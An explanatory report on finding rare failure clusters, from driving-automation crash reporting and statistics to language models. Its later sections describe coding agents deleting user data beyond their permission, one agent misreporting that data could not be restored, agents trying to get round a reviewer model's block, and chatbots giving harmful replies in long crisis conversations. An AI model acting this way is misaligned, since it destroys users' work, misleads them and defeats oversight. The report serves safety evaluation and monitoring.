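How Waymo found the scenes limits what the collection can reveal. The automatic filter relied on written criteria and on labels from software that detects and tracks objects. The filter could therefore miss a scene if nobody had written a criterion for it, or if the software had overlooked the object that made the scene dangerous. For the Spotlight group, a language model searched for particular rare objects.

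*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a collection of German driving scenes from Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, with experts' reasoning attached. As its title indicates, a model may describe the correct response to a rare scene and then plan something else. An evaluation that checks only the explanation would miss that failure.

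### Simulated rare scenes

A recorded scene can't show what happens after the software makes a mistake. If the software plans to drift towards a fire engine, the recording continues as if the car had stayed in its lane. Xu and colleagues accepted this limitation because realistic simulation of camera images was too expensive, but by 2026 such simulation had become much more practical.

AlpaSim, one such simulator, rebuilds real drives as three-dimensional scenes and redraws the camera images as the car moves. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* tested NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 in 300 reconstructed scenes for ten seconds each. With its standard settings, the model stayed on the road and caused no collisions in 252 scenes. The best version, with adjusted reasoning, did so in 262 and caused 7 collisions instead of 13, but it still failed in about one scene in eight.

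*OpenLongTail* (2026) used AlpaSim to test models trained with extra rare scenes, some of them synthetic. Two of the models collided in 12.5% of scenes at complex junctions and in none of the scenes with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or roadworks. The zeros may mean little, because a rate of 12.5% could be one collision in eight runs, which suggests that each category contained few runs. Even ten runs without a collision would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

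Newer simulators can create scenes instead of only replaying them. With *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a developer changes the weather, light and time of day by editing a text prompt, and moves lanes and vehicles by editing a simple map. To create scenes that are too rare in its original training data, a simulator needs additional training on examples. *M4World* (2026) adapted its simulator using a few real clips of a truck carrying a tree. The resulting synthetic clips helped a detector find more such trucks without noticeably harming its performance elsewhere.

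Simulation solves the shortage of data for a scene that a developer has already identified. *M4World* acknowledges that people usually define such cases one at a time, with a specific failure in mind. Simulated scenes may also be unrealistic. Feldman and colleagues traced the problem with emergency lights to glare inside a camera lens. A simulator trained mostly on ordinary driving may draw a convincing fire engine without reproducing that glare, in which case the car would pass the simulated test but fail on a real road in the dark.

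### Would more testing have been enough?

For many of these failures, driving more test miles would have been the wrong remedy, because somebody had already described the scene.

Hindsight makes almost any accident look foreseeable, so a fair test is whether anyone had put the scene in writing before the failures.

| Scene | Earlier written description |
|---|---|
| A stationary vehicle appears when the car ahead moves away | Tesla's owner's manual |
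| A car is already stopped on a fast road | Ford's rule for ignoring such objects at high speed |
| A school bus is letting children off | The traffic law of every US state |
| Roadworks close the route, or water covers the road | Waymo's criteria for WOD-E2E |
| An officer directs traffic and disappears behind a vehicle | Waymo's criteria include uniformed people directing traffic, but not losing sight of them |
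| A distant concert overloads the phone network | None known |

Tesla and Ford knew about the weakness and relied on drivers to compensate for it. Further road tests of the software would have confirmed what their engineers had already documented. It would have been more useful to test whether drivers notice a stopped vehicle.

The Waymo school bus failures better illustrate a foreseeable scene that the company did not test well enough. The rough estimate for Austin put the failure rate at about 1%, so 300 encounters with the new release would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault. If the fleet met 3,000 stopped buses in two million miles, 300 encounters would take about 200,000 miles of ordinary driving, or far fewer with staged buses. Waymo would have had to repeat the test for every release because earlier versions had behaved differently.

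Xu and colleagues published their criteria six months before Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes and a flooded road, so the company had already thought of both scene classes. That doesn't prove negligence, because a research collection is not a release test and a developer can name hundreds of scene classes. If each of 200 classes needed 300 encounters, a full check would take 60,000 runs per release. That many runs are feasible in simulation but not on a track, so the result of the check would depend heavily on how realistic the simulation is.

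Testing combinations of conditions takes even more runs. Just 20 conditions, such as rain, darkness or a passing lorry, can be combined in threes in 1,140 ways, and testing each combination 60 times would take 68,400 runs for one kind of scene. The officer who disappears behind a vehicle is probably such a case. The officer and the vehicle are both ordinary, but a tester would have to think of combining them at the right moment.

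How foreseeable a failure seems also depends on how narrowly one describes it. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, the company tried to portray the event as a freak accident, according to Koopman and Widen. The exact sequence was unusual, but they argue that a car that has just hit someone should not move until it has located that person, and a developer can test that rule without predicting how the collision happened.

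Some scenes appear only when many cars are on the road. A developer is unlikely to have listed a concert that strands cars on another street, and a test fleet would have seen it only if it was in the right city on the right evening. For such scenes, the first real test is a large fleet on public roads. ISO therefore requires companies to set up field monitoring before release and to reconsider the risk when a previously unidentified hazard is found.

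## How incident reports become a recognised cluster

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or dust. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars, so four crashes would not have stood out in any overall crash rate. NHTSA's published file lists no complaints from owners. The agency had records of the crashes because a federal order requires carmakers to report them, and its staff noticed what the four had in common.

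### What companies have to report

NHTSA first issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021. The agency's older early-warning scheme collected reports only once a quarter and did not identify cars with automation, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). It required a death to be reported only if someone had already alleged a defect.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the vehicle's driving automation system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company's duty to report begins when it receives "notice" of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the information. The deadline depends on the outcome of the crash and the level of automation.

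| Outcome of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
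| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital treatment and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days, partly because its own staff often did not follow up for several days. The extra time matters little for finding clusters, which usually take months to emerge. The amendment's narrower scope matters more, because a carmaker no longer has to report a Level 2 car hitting a barrier hard enough to need a tow truck if no airbag goes off and nobody goes to hospital.

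The order runs for three years from April 2025, but NHTSA also needs White House approval to collect the information. The last approval, from March 2023, covered three years, and in May 2026 the agency asked for three more. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) keeps the order unchanged for now and announces a plan to turn it into a permanent regulation. The agency declined to add near misses because of the burden on companies. It also declined to add total mileage because it regards the order as an "early-warning mechanism", not as a way to compare companies.

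Only a physical impact counts as a crash under the order, so Waymo did not have to include its vehicles' illegal passes of stopped school buses in these reports.

### Who reads the reports

NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year. It estimates that an analyst needs 15 minutes for three-quarters of them and an average of two hours for the rest. That adds up to 6,582 hours a year, or just over three full-time jobs. One advantage of such a small team is that an analyst who reads about a crash in fog in March may remember it when a report of another arrives in July, although people remember striking details, such as a fire engine, more easily than dull ones, such as a low chain.

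Systematic coding depends less on memory. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, describes how NHTSA analysts reviewed 1,493 crashes of automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. They assigned each crash a type based on its free-text narrative and data such as the area of damage. Of the 1,437 crashes that involved light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions and 21% were sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction.

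The analysts found smaller groups within these types. In 106 crashes, a car with no safety driver ran forwards into something. Chains, cables or ropes accounted for 12% of these and automatic gate arms for 10%, or about 23 crashes together. In one, the car touched a chain that closed off part of a car park. These crashes all involved a thin obstacle hanging across the car's path, which a form that recorded only "stationary object" would not have shown.

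Another group consisted of sideswipes that happened while the car was picking up passengers, typically when someone opened a door into passing traffic. These made up about a quarter of sideswipes of cars without a safety driver. There were none among cars with a safety driver, probably because test cars carry fewer passengers. Espeland makes no safety claims from these counts, and judging whether the cars handle chains or pick-ups badly would require knowing how many of each they encountered.

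### Why a few crashes can be enough

If crashes of one kind happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When λ is the expected number, the probability of seeing *k* or more is

P(*k* or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summed over *i* from 0 to *k* − 1

Suppose a fleet with no special weakness in poor visibility would average 0.5 crashes in those conditions over some period. The chance of four or more is 0.18%, or about 1 in 570. Now suppose the same fleet would average 50 rear-end crashes and has 54. That excess is slightly larger, but chance alone would produce 54 or more about 30% of the time.

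| Expected crashes | Crashes needed before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (below 1 in 1,000) | Multiple of the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 133 | 1.3 |

A few crashes can therefore be strong evidence when the trait they share is rare. The table also shows that so few crashes can reveal a problem only if the rare scene is several times more dangerous than expected.

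The weak point in this calculation is λ, the expected number of crashes, because it depends on how much the fleet drove in fog. If λ were really 2, the probability of four or more crashes would be 14%, and the pattern might be a coincidence. NHTSA did not have to settle this before it opened the Tesla case. An investigation does not commit anyone to a recall, so it is reasonable to open one on weaker evidence, and the agency can then demand mileage and other data.

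Choosing the category after seeing the crashes also exaggerates the evidence, as it does in slice discovery. If an analyst might notice any of 500 shared traits, such as fog, a bridge or a horse trailer, and each has an expected count of 0.5, there is a 58% chance that at least one will appear in four or more crashes by luck.

Investigators can avoid this problem by fixing the definition first and counting only later crashes. With only one category being tested, the probability of three further fog crashes in an equally long period would be 1.4%. During its investigation, NHTSA revised its list of Tesla crashes at emergency scenes, but three of the crashes it added had happened after the investigation opened, so they are better evidence than the crashes that prompted it.

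Duplicate reports mislead most when counts are small. If one crash is expected, three are unremarkable, since chance produces three or more 8% of the time. But if two companies report each crash and an analyst counts six, the probability of a count at least that high appears to be 0.06%. Earlier versions of NHTSA's crash-reporting order often required both a vehicle's operator and its software developer to report. The 2025 version normally requires one report per crash, and NHTSA marks reports of the same incident. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the matching can fail when a field such as the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong.

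### Looking for a pattern without exposure data

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because doctors and patients report suspected side effects but the regulator rarely knows how many people took the drug without trouble. Regulators often use the reporting odds ratio, which compares the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for others. The same calculation works for cars. In an invented example, 16 of 200 reports about System A concern emergency scenes, compared with 5 of 500 about its peers.

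| | Emergency scene | Any other scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 16 | 184 | 200 |
| Its peers | 5 | 495 | 500 |

The ratio is (16 / 184) / (5 / 495), or about 8.6. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3.1 to 24, because the peers have only five reports in the category. Drug-safety analysts often treat a ratio as a signal worth investigating if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, and System A meets both conditions.

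This ratio cancels out overall differences in reporting. System A's maker might learn of 90% of its crashes while its peers learn of only 30% of theirs, but the ratio stays the same as long as each company is equally likely to learn of every kind of crash.

Publicity can break that condition. After news stories about Teslas and fire engines, for example, owners, police and lawyers may report such crashes more often, and may mention automation they would previously have left out. If publicity had tripled the emergency-scene reports for System A alone, the ratio without publicity would be about 2.9.

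The ratio can also rise because a system improves. If an update halved System A's other crashes from 184 to 92, the ratio would double to 17, even though emergency scenes had become no more dangerous. A system that people use mainly on motorways will also have a high share of its crashes there, whatever its faults. A high ratio is a reason to look at the crashes, but it can't replace a failure rate.

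### Grouping narratives by computer

Analysts can calculate the odds ratio only for a category that someone has already named. To find unnamed categories, they can group the narratives by meaning, using embeddings as slice discovery does for images. They then give a language model a sample from each group to generate a description, such as "car hits a hanging chain in a car park", and check the description against the full reports. Companies now apply similar methods to chatbot conversations, which the next section covers.

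The groups may reflect how companies write their reports rather than what happened. Several narratives that Espeland quotes end by stating, in almost identical words, that the Level 4 system was on at impact. A program that gave weight to such stock phrases could group the reports by company. Removing the phrases first would help, as would asking a language model to summarise only the events.

Small groups are also easy to miss. If a program divides 9,574 reports into 50 groups, the average group has about 190, and the program will probably put five crashes in fog into a larger group of single-car crashes. With more groups, the fog crashes could have their own, but the analyst would have more coincidences to check.

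Once someone suspects a pattern, a language model can also search every narrative for it, as SemSlicer does with comments. If 20 of the 9,574 reports involved a stopped emergency vehicle, a model that correctly flagged 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would select about 115 reports, 19 of them correctly. An analyst could check all 115 in about 29 hours, at 15 minutes each, so a 1% false-positive rate is tolerable here.

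None of these methods can find a trait that the narrative omits. If a company's reports don't mention low sun, for example, its crashes will not be grouped under glare.

### When the narrative is secret

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. The agency still sees all three, so confidentiality mainly prevents outsiders from finding a pattern or checking whether the agency has missed one.

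Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports and has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them, according to Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026). GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. The Washington Post sued for access to Tesla's records. A federal judge agreed that releasing the narratives and version data would harm Tesla competitively, but was not persuaded that releasing the field on operating conditions would (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026).

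Lambert's news site, Electrek, works around the gaps by matching the remaining fields to local news. A report still gives the city, month, car model, speed and time of the crash, which is often enough to identify a fatal accident. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two unusual crashes among the matches. In October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway, and another did the same in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was on and the cars were stationary.

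Two crashes with such a rare trait deserve attention, but the public record doesn't show why the cars stopped. The software may have braked when nothing was in the way, or it may have stopped on purpose because the driver had become unresponsive. These two causes would need different fixes, and the withheld narratives might show which one applies.

Tesla's robotaxi crashes show how much a narrative can add to an incident report. In May 2026 the company released all 17 narratives it had withheld, and two described the same kind of mistake, in which a safety monitor in the car asked for help and a remote operator took over and crashed. One operator drove into a metal fence at 8 mph and the other into a construction barricade at 9 mph. When a third robotaxi crashed under remote control in Houston, Electrek (2026) could connect it to the earlier two. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened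 in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* also found that most of the 17 crashes were not the automated system's fault, so withholding the narratives had hidden evidence in Tesla's favour as well.

### Crashes that the company never hears about

A company can report only the crashes it knows of. Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile network if there is a signal and the antenna survives. NHTSA found that Tesla largely received data only on crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, meaning an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. That leaves out most crashes, since airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA's investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

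The share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla misses may be lower than 82%, because seat-belt tensioners can fire without an airbag, crashes at motorway speed are more violent than average, and Tesla also hears about crashes from owners and lawyers. The larger problem for finding clusters is that the share missed varies with the scene. Suppose a weakness at fire engines and a weakness at lines of cones each cause 100 crashes. If 80 of the first group but only 5 of the second set off an airbag, the fire-engine problem will look sixteen times as common in the telemetry.

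Most of the other Level 2 carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes, so they probably missed even more than Tesla did. Tesla's large share of the reports partly reflects better data collection, and Lambert thinks its cars also drive the most miles with assistance on. For this reason, NHTSA avoided simply comparing report counts and also looked at the circumstances of each crash.

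Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla reports that had come in several months or more after the crashes, many of them in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA lists more than 120 reports in question and asks about crashes that customers may have reported to Tesla but that Tesla never passed on. Late reports distort crash counts over time, because the months with missing reports look safe and a batch can look like a surge in crashes.

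A company may have trouble finding data it already holds. In the fog and glare investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying similar crashes. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. At a trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla's lawyer explained why key data had appeared late by telling jurors, "We didn’t think we had it, and we found out we did", according to The Spokesman-Review.

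### Outside sources and near misses

Sources outside the company don't depend on an airbag or a data link, so they fill some of these gaps, though each has gaps of its own.

| Source | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company telemetry | Severe crashes, almost immediately | Minor crashes, and errors that the software does not register |
| Owners' complaints | Near misses that alarmed the driver | Errors that the driver never noticed |
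| Police | Crashes and traffic offences | Whether a privately owned car was driving with assistance on |
| Schools with cameras on their buses | Illegal passes, with or without a crash | Anything away from the bus |
| Fire services | Cars that obstruct crews | Scenes that the cars passed safely |
| The press | Fatal or strange events | Routine ones |

A robotaxi company sees far more than the table suggests an ordinary carmaker can, because it owns the fleet and its cars record continuously. But the company decides how much of that data to publish, so the Austin school district's count was a useful independent check on Waymo's repair. Company staff can also be a source. According to a 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, former Tesla employees who labelled video described repeatedly seeing cars that would not pull over for emergency vehicles. Their accounts don't include a rate, but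 they suggest that a company can hold evidence of a cluster without it reaching a regulator.

Near misses and citations reveal a cluster sooner than crashes do, because most failures end without a collision. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 emergency scenes a month, fails at 1% of them, and crashes in one of every 500 failures. It will have 100 failures a month but only one crash every five months. An observer who needs three events to see a pattern would wait about 15 months for three crashes but less than a day for three failures.

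Failure counts also show whether a repair worked much sooner than crash counts do. At the same rates, an update that halves the failure rate cuts failures from 100 a month to 50, which is obvious within weeks. Crashes fall from one every five months to one every ten, and it would take many years to distinguish that change from luck. The citations in Austin were therefore better evidence about Waymo's repair than the absence of injured children was.

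Near misses are harder to count consistently than crashes. One driver may complain about late braking that another considers normal, and a school that installs cameras will record more offences even if nobody drives worse. Near misses also vary in how close they came to causing harm, so a thousand cautious passes of an empty bus may matter less than one beside a child. A regulator would have to define the event narrowly, for example as any pass of a bus with its stop arm out, and count encounters as well as failures.

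NHTSA acts on evidence of unsafe driving that involves no crash, although its crash-reporting order doesn't collect it. In October 2026, the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The file records no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether they justify an investigation.

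## Clusters found in the use of language models

Chatbot developers have a fuller record of their products' behaviour than most carmakers do, because their servers process every conversation. But nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations a week, and a dangerous reply produces no signal as clear as an airbag deployment. Two clusters, one involving people in acute distress and the other coding agents that destroy data, became widely known only after individual users or their families spoke out.

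### Users in acute distress

The first class of scene is a conversation in which the user shows signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or mania, often over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then break its own rules many messages later.

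A longer conversation is more likely to include a bad reply, even if the model doesn't become less reliable as the conversation goes on. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1% after 10 replies and 39% after 500. If the risk per reply rises to 1 in 100 after the first hundred replies, the chance of at least one bad reply after 500 is 98%.

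OpenAI did not explain why the training degrades. Rarity is probably one cause, since very long conversations with someone in crisis must be a tiny share of the training examples. Language models also tend to match the preceding text, so hundreds of messages that share a user's dark or deluded view may outweigh what the model learned to do in short exchanges.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had admitted that its GPT-4o model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". On the day of the statement about long conversations, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI denied responsibility and said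 ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

Counting mentions can't settle the dispute, because a chatbot that kept urging someone to call a crisis line would also mention suicide often. Both accounts could be partly right, since the weakness OpenAI described is that good replies early on give way to bad ones later. According to OpenAI, a California court has since combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding.

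OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides estimates of exposure, which many of the driving cases lack. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these small shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

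These estimates are rough because even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones when the event is rare. OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its standard tests covered statements of suicidal intent and requests for instructions, but not psychosis, mania or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for these in October and applied them to the August model. (A system card is a developer's document describing a model's safety tests.) The August model gave acceptable replies in only 27% of the difficult mental health cases.

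OpenAI updated the model on 3 October with help from more than 170 clinicians. It measured the improvement in three ways.

| Area | Acceptable replies in OpenAI's automated test, August and October | Fall in bad replies in that test | Estimated fall in real use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27%, then 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
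| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, then 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, then 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The automated test probably overstates the update's improvement, because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each mishandle a random 10% of conversations. If a test consists only of the first model's failures, the first model scores zero and the second scores 90%, although they are equally good. The estimate from real use avoids this bias, but it relies on OpenAI's own definitions and automatic detection. The clinicians are the most independent judges, and they saw the smallest improvement. However, they compared the update with an older model, and any two of them agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies.

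The October work included a new set of difficult long conversations, in which OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. By 2026 the company was also using tests in which a program plays a distressed user and adapts to each reply. Earlier tests graded only the final reply in a fixed conversation, so they could not measure how a model's own replies steer a conversation towards danger. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the share of replies in these simulated conversations that complied with OpenAI's rules. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

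| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

The repair did not hold in a later release, a regression like Waymo's school bus fault. The share of rule-breaking replies in the self-harm conversations rose from 2.3% with GPT-5.4 to 14.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not explain the increase when it published the scores. The share was 5.3% for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, so the decline did not affect the whole generation equally.

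These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and the scores are for the model without the additional filters that protect ChatGPT's users. The measure also counts individual replies, so it does not show how failures are distributed across conversations. If 14% of replies break the rules, most conversations could contain one or two such replies, or every reply could break the rules in one conversation out of seven.

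OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors, so GPT-6 Sol has probably not regained GPT-5.4's self-harm score. OpenAI also found GPT-5.5 Instant, the default chat model in May 2026, largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in these tests.

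**Warning signs across separate conversations.** OpenAI has since widened this class of scenes to include warning signs spread across conversations. A user may reveal an intention in one conversation and ask an innocent-sounding question in another, and neither looks alarming alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy similar to the memory that the robotaxi needed when it lost sight of a police officer. The remedy, called safety summaries, consists of short notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and shows to the model only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

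In OpenAI's tests, the updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI did not publish the starting levels. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 40% or 10% of responses unsafe. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and a wrong note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a warning sign.

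Outside researchers have found a similar weakness when danger is implied. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues gave eight models 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which the user's delusions gradually grew. The models offered help or a warning in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and did worse when the user's harmful intention was implicit. Those models are now old. Most independent tests still use small sets of simulated conversations, and it is largely unknown how closely these resemble what people in distress write.

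### Coding agents that destroy data

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and operate other software. The second class of scene occurs when an agent has permission to change real data, no copy is easily available, and its next command would destroy something the user wants to keep.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. In the same month, a coding agent from Google tried to create a folder on a user's computer and did not detect that the attempt had failed. When it moved the user's files to the missing folder one at a time, each file overwrote the one before.

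A year later, two developers reported losing data while using GPT-5.6 Sol. Bruno Lemos posted a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which emptied his database. Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. He had chosen a mode that gives the agent full access to the computer. A software vendor's blog, hyrax.dev (2026), attributes his loss to an error in handling the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder. The agent ran a deletion command on that folder 81 minutes into the session.

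The immediate causes differ, so this cluster resembles the Tesla crashes more than the Waymo school bus fault. Google's agent tracked the state of the computer incorrectly, while Replit's did not follow an instruction. In every case, nothing prevented the agent from carrying out an irreversible command.

The standard tests of coding ability, such as SWE-bench, give a model a fault to repair and check whether the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. The model works in a temporary copy of the software, which contains nothing of value for it to destroy and which the testers discard afterwards. A model that deleted an unrelated folder along the way would usually lose no marks.

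OpenAI later added a test of destructive actions to the system cards for its coding models. It says a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently delete files. For the test, OpenAI plants changes in the agent's workspace that appear to be the user's own work, then measures whether the agent preserves them while doing its task. Scores rose from 66% for GPT-5-Codex to 88% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

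The scores for the GPT-5.6 generation were lower.

| Model | Preserved the user's data | Preserved the data and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

The last column matters because an agent that did nothing would preserve everything, so a score for avoidance alone rewards excessive caution. A driving system could similarly avoid every missed detection by braking all the time. GPT-5.6 Sol equalled its predecessor in the last column. The fall from 88% to 83% is at least partly because OpenAI had tested earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, whereas it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them.

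The test only loosely resembles the reported incidents. It mostly concerns edits in a workspace, whereas Lemkin and Lemos lost databases and Shumer lost his home folder. An agent could learn to leave a colleague's unfinished code alone and still run a deletion command in the wrong place.

Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, an OpenAI employee allowed it to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the work running on them and deleted files. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI's monitoring system picked up the case, and the company described it in the system card of 9 July 2026. The card warned that the model sometimes went beyond what users intended and advised people to supervise it, particularly during long tasks.

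Under that advice, the user must supervise the agent constantly, as a driver must supervise a car with Level 2 automation, but an agent can delete a folder before anyone has time to read the command.

**Results for newer models.** GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in three kinds of test.

- In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of tasks and Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI added its usual policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, both scored 0.0%.
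- OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents, and had both models redo the last step in a simulated workspace. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra.
- A second model can review risky commands and block them. After such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of trials and Astra in none.

The gap between 73 and 34 is too large to be due to chance. Serious misbehaviour here means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or misusing passwords, so the figures do not measure data loss alone. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in every 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out a million similar tasks a day would see more than 600 flags daily.

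GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.0% in the office test with the confirmation policy, but in the month of its release, users reported that it had destroyed data. The test covers email, web browsing and project management, so it doesn't include the scenes in which they lost their data. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned this, Astra still had 57% fewer flags.

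Long sessions seem to be a weakness for agents as well as chatbots. OpenAI's "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra, received a series of related tasks in which their permissions changed without an explicit announcement. The monitor flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of the samples contained a severe breach. More tasks mean more chances to overstep, so the increase may not reflect a decline like the one in ChatGPT's safeguards.

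The more dependable fixes limit what an agent can reach. After Lemkin's loss, Replit separated customers' development databases from their live ones, so an agent working on a development database could no longer empty a live one. This resembles keeping robotaxis off freeways, but it prevents little useful work, because the company knows exactly where its live databases are and most coding work doesn't need them. It doesn't protect users who deliberately give an agent full access, as Shumer did.

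### Searching conversations without reading them

Both cases became known because someone recognised a harm and made it public. To find clusters that nobody has reported, developers use language models to sort conversations by meaning. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an influential system of this kind in *Clio*. The system works in four main steps.

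1. **Summarise.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. **Embed.** Another program turns each summary into an embedding, as Domino does with images.
3. **Group.** A standard clustering method puts summaries with similar embeddings together.
4. **Describe.** A model reads a sample of the summaries in each group, along with some similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and description that fit only the group.

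Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad heading such as health and move down to narrower ones. It discards groups that come from too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts read these descriptions, so they don't need to open any conversations.

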